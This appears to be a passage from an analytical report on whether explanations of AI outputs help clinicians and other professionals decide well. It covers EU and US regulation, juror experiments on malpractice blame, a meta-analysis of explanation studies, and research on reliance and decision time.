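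Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement is useful because some of the Allegheny screeners followed scores they disagreed with to avoid criticism.

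Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer for a clear explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them that they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but not to systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. The professional has to be able to describe what part the model played, but does not necessarily need to know how it calculated a score.

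Legislators have since changed the timetable through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. Cooley reports that it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postpones most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 13 and 14. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses. Data Protection Report (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to National Law Review. A practical reason for the delay is to give a standards committee time to specify how developers can comply, because "transparent enough" is difficult to test without a standard.

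It is less certain whether Article 86 applies yet. It is outside Chapter III, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed, so the right appears to apply already. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, which are defined in Chapter III. A deployer could argue that the right has no practical effect until the provisions defining those systems apply. Even if that argument fails, a deployer may have trouble explaining an output before Article 13 obliges the developer to help.

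Developers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. A hospital therefore cannot wait until 2028 to train its doctors, although general training will not teach them how a particular model behaves.

### One alert under all three sets of rules

Suppose a hospital's record software estimates that a patient has a 70% risk of developing sepsis within four hours. It alerts a nurse and lists high lactate and fast breathing as the main reasons. The model has worked correctly, but the laboratory has attached another patient's lactate result to this patient's record.

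Under the FDA's guidance, this alert is a device because the decision is urgent, and its developer cannot avoid oversight by adding a better explanation. The agency's recommendations for exempt software, including the advice to point out unexpected inputs, do not apply to it. That advice would be particularly useful here because, if the patient's lactate was normal two hours earlier, a warning about the sudden jump might lead the nurse to ask for a new test.

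Under the certification rule, until 28 December 2026 the nurse can follow a link to read how the developer tested the model. She might learn that most of its alerts are false, which is a good reason to check the patient before calling for antibiotics. After that date, she can read this information only if the developer or the hospital still provides it. Either way, the card will not show that the lactate result belongs to someone else.

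If the hospital is in the European Union and the alert counts as a high-risk medical device, Articles 13 and 14 will apply from August 2028. The nurse or doctor overseeing the alert must then be able to interpret the 70% and to disregard it. The patient could demand an explanation under Article 86 only if the alert also fell under a listed use, such as emergency triage.

| | US device exemption | US certification rule | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 |
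|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Developers who want the exemption | Developers of certified record software | Developers of high-risk systems |
| About the model | Purpose, inputs, data, test results | 31 attributes, including funding and monitoring | Purpose, accuracy, limitations |
| About one patient's result | Relevant details, missing or unexpected inputs | Nothing | Help with explaining the output, where applicable |
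| The sepsis alert | Does not qualify | Covered until 28 December 2026 | Covered from 2 August 2028, if a high-risk device |

If the same hospital used a model to estimate a patient's risk of a serious infection over the next year, and her doctor saw the result at a routine appointment, the software could qualify for the American exemption. Its developer would then have reason to show the doctor the model's inputs and any gaps in the patient's data, and the doctor would have time to read them. American rules thus encourage developers to explain more when decisions are less urgent. This makes sense if the FDA examines urgent tools thoroughly, but the nurse with the wrong lactate result must still find the mistake herself.

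### Who gets the blame

All three sets of rules leave the decision with the professional. Information about a model may help her disagree with its output, but it may also make her easier to blame. If a hospital has given a doctor a page about the model's limits, a patient's lawyer can ask why she did not take them into account.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with AI carries a legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, who considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who worked on the study, warned that such a radiologist could be in a worse position than one who missed something without using AI.

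AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologists less severely when they knew how often the AI was wrong. This is a good argument for publishing error rates. If only one alert in five is correct, as at Duke, a doctor will dismiss many false alerts for every one she should have acted on. Jurors will hear only about the patient who was harmed, so her decision may look reckless if they don't know the error rate.

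Doctors may be legally safer following AI than overriding it. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected a model's advice to give either standard or nonstandard treatment. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think.

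Together, the two experiments suggest that doctors have a legal reason to follow AI even when they doubt it. If so, the courts could encourage the over-reliance that regulators want explanations to prevent. The evidence is limited because the participants judged invented cases, and real juries hear from expert witnesses on both sides. Even so, doctors may act on what they expect a jury to think.

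The way a hospital organises the work also affects how people assign blame. In a study that Penn State announced in March 2026, mock jurors considered a radiologist who used AI and missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with permanent brain damage. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the researchers randomly split nearly 300 jurors into two groups. Almost 75% of those told that the radiologist had read the scan once thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those told that the radiologist had read it twice.

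The second reading did not help this patient, because the radiologist repeated the mistake. It only made the radiologist look more careful. A hospital might therefore introduce second readings to protect itself in court, even though they would take up some of the time that AI was supposed to save. Disclosure can be misused in the same way. A hospital could require doctors to tick a box confirming that they have read the model card, which would record their responsibility without helping them recognise a wrong output.

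Provider groups want to shift more of the responsibility to developers. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that these groups are asking the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. In August, the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

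As the providers say, a doctor cannot test a model at the bedside, but developers cannot do all the testing either. The weakness of Epic's first sepsis model emerged only when it was tested against a hospital's own records. It would be fairest to hold developers responsible for what they claim about a model, hospitals for testing it on their own patients, and doctors for the checks they had the time and information to make.

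### What professionals need in order to disagree

The information these rules require is most useful for recognising patients the model does not suit, such as a child when the developer tested it only on adults. Explanations of individual outputs are supposed to help when the model suits the patient and its output is still wrong, but heat maps did little to protect clinicians from deliberately biased advice.

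Professionals whose job is to check AI output can disagree with it often. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the government insurance programme, will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures do not show that the clinicians were always right, or that they would have noticed a request that the AI had wrongly approved. They were also assigned to review these requests, whereas a nurse who receives an alert has to fit the check in among other work.

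The public knows about these reversals because the government kept records and a campaign group sued to obtain them. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals keep similar records of the alerts that staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. If a hospital also recorded what happened to the patients, it could check whether its doctors disagreed with the model in the right cases. A doctor could then defend an override by citing how often similar overrides had been right. If staff almost never disagreed with the model, the hospital would have reason to ask whether they had the time or authority to do so.

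## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares ten of the cases. In cells with two figures, the first is for experts who saw the explanation and the second is for the comparison.

| Who acted | What they saw | Faithful? | Compared with | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and doctors checking a pneumonia model | The model itself | Yes | Black boxes, for accuracy only | Not tested | They found the asthma error before anyone used the model |
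| Sonographers estimating fetal age | Matching training images | Mostly | Prediction alone | Average error over all images 14.3 days, not clearly better than 15.7 | Not separated |
| Intensive care staff reading alerts | Two conflicting feature attributions | Unknown | Each other | Most accepted the conflict; no decisions measured | Not tested |
| Hospital clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure | Heat maps | Uncertain | Prediction alone | 77.4% accurate, against 75.9% | 63.9% accurate, against 61.7% |
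| Radiologists looking for lung lesions | Heat maps | Uncertain | Score alone | Followed 82.1%, against 72.4% | Overruled 50.8%, against 57.7% |
| Primary care physicians diagnosing skin disease | Written explanations | No | Prediction alone | Gain over all photographs 17.7 points, not clearly worse than 25.8 | Hardly any change |
| Radiologists reading CT and MRI cases | Step-by-step reasoning | Unknown | Short answers | Followed 92%, against 89% | Followed about equally often |
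| Nurses and physicians using Duke's sepsis alerts | A one-page summary of the model | No explanation given | Care before the system | Completed treatment steps more often, after several changes at once | Not measured |
| Intensive care doctors prescribing for sepsis | The five most important features | Unknown | Suggested doses alone | Prescriptions shifted about equally | No agreed right answer |
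| Child welfare screeners | A score without reasons | No explanation given | Corrected scores | Not measured | Decisions often matched the true record, mainly when the score was too low |

Only five of these cases compared the same kind of output with and without an explanation: fetal age, respiratory failure, lung lesions, skin disease and sepsis doses. Among the five, explanations clearly improved decisions only in the search for lung lesions, where they led radiologists to accept more of the model's correct predictions. Explanations did not clearly help experts reject wrong output in any of the five.

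The explanations that helped were not clearly more faithful to the model than those that didn't. The sonographers gained little from seeing images that the model used, while the radiologists gained from heat maps that may have described the model poorly. Faithfulness was not enough by itself, but the cases differ too much in other ways to show that it is unimportant.

The cases differ more clearly in what else the experts could consult. Doctors could check the asthma rule against what they knew of hospital care, and screeners could check a score against a family's records. The sonographers and the primary care physicians had little to check an explanation against.

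### How the comparison decides the result

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. The experiments used different tasks and scales, so Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explanation}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference in average accuracy between the two groups, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. The last column of the next table gives the effects in percentage points, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points.

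| AI with explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Example in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 5.2 |
| Prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.9 |

The first row supports the claim that explainable AI moderately improves decisions, but the second row shows that most of the improvement probably comes from the prediction. Because the two rows draw on partly different experiments, subtracting one from the other would not give the exact benefit of the prediction.

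Even the small effect in the second row may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or participants excluded after the fact. Compared with the prediction alone, explanations had an effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. In the comparison with no support, the effect was instead larger in the low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

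An effect of 0.09 is also very hard to detect. A simple experiment with two groups would need about 1,900 people in each for an 80% chance of finding it, compared with about 60 in each for an effect of 0.52. The respiratory failure experiment, one of the largest with clinicians, had fewer than 240 per group. A hospital study that finds no significant benefit from explanations therefore cannot rule out a benefit of the size Haag estimated.

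The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Haag measured only accuracy, so reliance could have changed even where the effect was near zero. The analysis included lay people and left out experiments in which the same person worked both with and without explanations, as the sonographers did.

Experiments with professionals can give the same result. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, tested 87 optometrists who decided which patients to refer for glaucoma. AI support raised their accuracy from 51% to 60%. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further and increased over-reliance on the AI.

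A third possible comparison is with whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 74 studies to make this comparison. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations did not change this.

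With explanations, the sonographers did much better than without AI, about as well as with the prediction alone, and much worse than the model by itself.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 studies to see whether participants had been able to learn from experience. Only ten studies had conditions that let participants find out whether their answers were right. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (interval 0.11 to 0.48). When participants had both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together did better by 0.30, though that interval includes zero.

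Feedback may teach people which explanations often accompany errors. But no study in the collection randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain their different results. Feedback is also not always enough, since people who read GPT-4o's explanations followed more of its wrong predictions even though they got feedback after every answer.

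### Why there is so little evidence

Most research on explanations doesn't test them with the people who are supposed to use them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation with people.

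The true share of papers that tested explanations with people is probably higher. Suh and colleagues did not search for the phrase "user study", a common name for such a test, and their search could easily miss an abstract that described its participants as radiologists or nurses. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations with people.

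Many of the tests that do exist are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students, and some had only two or three domain experts. Some only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, which cannot show whether anyone would make better decisions.

Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies were hard to reproduce and that their participants and settings differed from those of real use. Most also lacked a comparison with a baseline or a *placebo explanation*, which looks like a real explanation but carries no useful information about the output. A placebo would be especially useful in the cases above. If radiologists followed a model just as often when the colours on the X-ray were random, the heat map's content could not be their reason for following it.

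### The argument for fewer new methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argued in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that explanations rarely influence real work, and that people often generate them and then discard them without doing anything differently. Rudin, who had earlier argued for interpretable models, co-wrote the paper with nine others.

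Moshkovitz and colleagues blame the order in which researchers work, developing a method before they decide who will use it, what that person will do with it and how anyone could show that it had failed. To test this, they had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining what the explanation should achieve, and 11% as including a user study. In a sample of 25, its answers matched the team's 88% of the time.

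They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 38% had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Yet 76% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. These results are stronger evidence that people struggle to check and use explanations than that explanations rarely change anything. The respondents had mostly used the methods to study data, build trust or debug models, so the survey provides little evidence about whether explanations help a nurse respond to an alert.

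The paper exempts research on how models work internally from user testing if its main goal is scientific understanding. The exemption is reasonable because a discovery about how a network represents a disease can be true and important even if no doctor ever uses it. It also covers a large part of the field. In the survey of papers, 19% concerned *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, and 31% concerned explanations in terms of concepts a model has learned. The total used to calculate the 11% figure for user studies includes such papers, so the figure may overstate how often researchers neglect a test they needed to run.

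Whether researchers need to recruit experts depends on what they claim. Researchers who study a network's internal calculations to understand deep learning do not need to recruit doctors unless they say their method will help doctors decide when to trust a diagnosis.

When a method is meant to help people make decisions, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to name the user and the action an explanation should support. Their example is a heat map that correctly marks a breast lesion. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map adds no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

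In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman gives a more fundamental reason why explanations may add little. Software calculates a feature attribution from the patient's data and the model's prediction, so a perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing more about the patient from it. A real doctor may still benefit, because the attribution might draw her attention to a lactate result she had overlooked.

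Hullman and her colleagues recommend working out how much room a task leaves for improvement before testing an explanation on people. They compare the results of making the best possible decision from each case's details with the results of always making whichever one decision works best overall. If a nurse should visit every patient with an alert whatever the record shows, no explanation can improve the decision to visit, but one might still improve the later decision about antibiotics.

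### Reliability on similar past cases

Another option is to tell the expert how often the model has been right about similar cases. This adds information from other patients, which an explanation of one prediction usually lacks. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 American adults recruited online, who were not clinicians. Participants used details such as age, education and occupation to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right about 80% of the time, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

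The researchers estimated the first model's reliability by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the first would be wrong. The tree grouped people with similar characteristics, and some participants saw how often the first model had been right about the relevant group. Others saw the first model's confidence in its prediction instead.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
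|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Showing accuracy on similar cases therefore seemed useful, but a plain confidence score did just as well and is easier to produce. Stating the overall accuracy did little, perhaps because one figure for every case cannot show which predictions to doubt.

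The benefit depended on whether the extra figure was reliable. The researchers chose the cases so that for half of the model's errors, the figure was below 80%, a fair warning that the prediction might be wrong. For the other half, it was misleadingly high. The next table shows how each figure changed the odds that participants followed the model, compared with seeing the prediction alone. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

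| | Accuracy on similar cases | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Model wrong, figure low | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Model wrong, figure high | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Participants used the figures sensibly, so misleading figures led them to follow more wrong advice. Misleading figures for accuracy on similar cases seemed to do less harm than misleading confidence figures, but the difference was not significant.

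*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by largely the same researchers, applies these results to physicians and describes reliability on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results do not support this, because when the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw the reliability figure were more likely to follow its prediction than people who saw no figure.

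A hospital could still try the idea with its own records, for example by showing how many of the last 100 alerts for patients like the current one were correct. It would have to decide which patients are similar, and a rare combination of conditions might leave too few of them for a useful count. The decision tree in the experiment was only 66% accurate at telling the model's right predictions from its wrong ones.

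### Evidence that people can check

Explanations may work better when they give people an argument or observation they can check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each person saw six right and four wrong answers from ChatGPT-5, in one of four formats.

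| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reasons written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Reasons written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, which is what designers of explanations hope for. They also did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, but they failed to correct more than half of its errors.

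The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw written reasons and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance. One possible reason for the lack of benefit is that people can check an argument about a logic question using only the words on the page, whereas a description of a pattern can sound right without matching it. Different language models wrote the reasons in the two experiments, so the quality of the reasons may also have differed.

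Like the people answering logic questions, the factory workers who inspected circuit boards could check the AI's explanation, in their case by looking at the highlighted spot on the board. A screener would find it much harder to confirm that a family's history makes a removal more likely over the next two years.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An expert who decides before seeing the model's output can compare her own opinion with the model's. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight sleep specialists, who marked brief awakenings on overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. The specialists sometimes had AI help from the start and sometimes used it to review their own finished work. The AI was either a black box or a transparent version that showed feature attributions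 and confidence scores.

When the specialists used the AI for review, they marked individual awakenings about 30% better with the transparent version than with the black box. This is one of the more promising results for explanations, but the transparent version also showed the model's confidence, so the attributions may not account for all of the improvement. Reviewing also took longer, and most of the specialists preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

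Experts can still over-rely on a model when they make their own judgement before seeing its output. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026), 17 clinicians assessed patients' risk of sepsis before and after seeing AI predictions with explanations. One display gave a fixed summary of the important features, and the other let clinicians explore the model interactively. The clinicians moved their assessments towards the AI's predictions whether those were right or wrong.

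Experience in intensive care seemed to matter more than the display. Judging by the percentages, six of the seven clinicians with such experience resisted the wrong prediction with either display. Among the other ten, five resisted it with the fixed summary but only two with the interactive version. These groups are tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that letting people explore a model makes them more critical of it.

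Cohen and colleagues separated the steps further in a visual puzzle experiment with 27 people. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

### What explanations cost in time

*Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect both the accuracy and the efficiency of ophthalmologists. Its title suggests a concern that explanations can slow their work.

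In other experiments, the effect of explanations on decision time varied. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists checked photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Adding explanations to the model's predictions did little to improve their accuracy but made their decisions significantly faster. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), an experiment with 22 physicians, the format of an explanation affected how long a diagnosis took and how much mental effort it required, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that clinicians took about as long with an interpretable tool as without any AI.

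Faster decisions are not always better. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports how long health professionals took to decide when they agreed or disagreed with a model.

| Median time per case | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Disagreed with the model | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

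Clinicians agreed with the model significantly faster when given explanations. They also took 23 seconds longer to disagree, though that difference could be due to chance. The paper attributes the faster agreement to over-reliance, but clinicians could also have been quickly confirming correct predictions. Researchers would have to report the times separately for right and wrong predictions to tell these apart.
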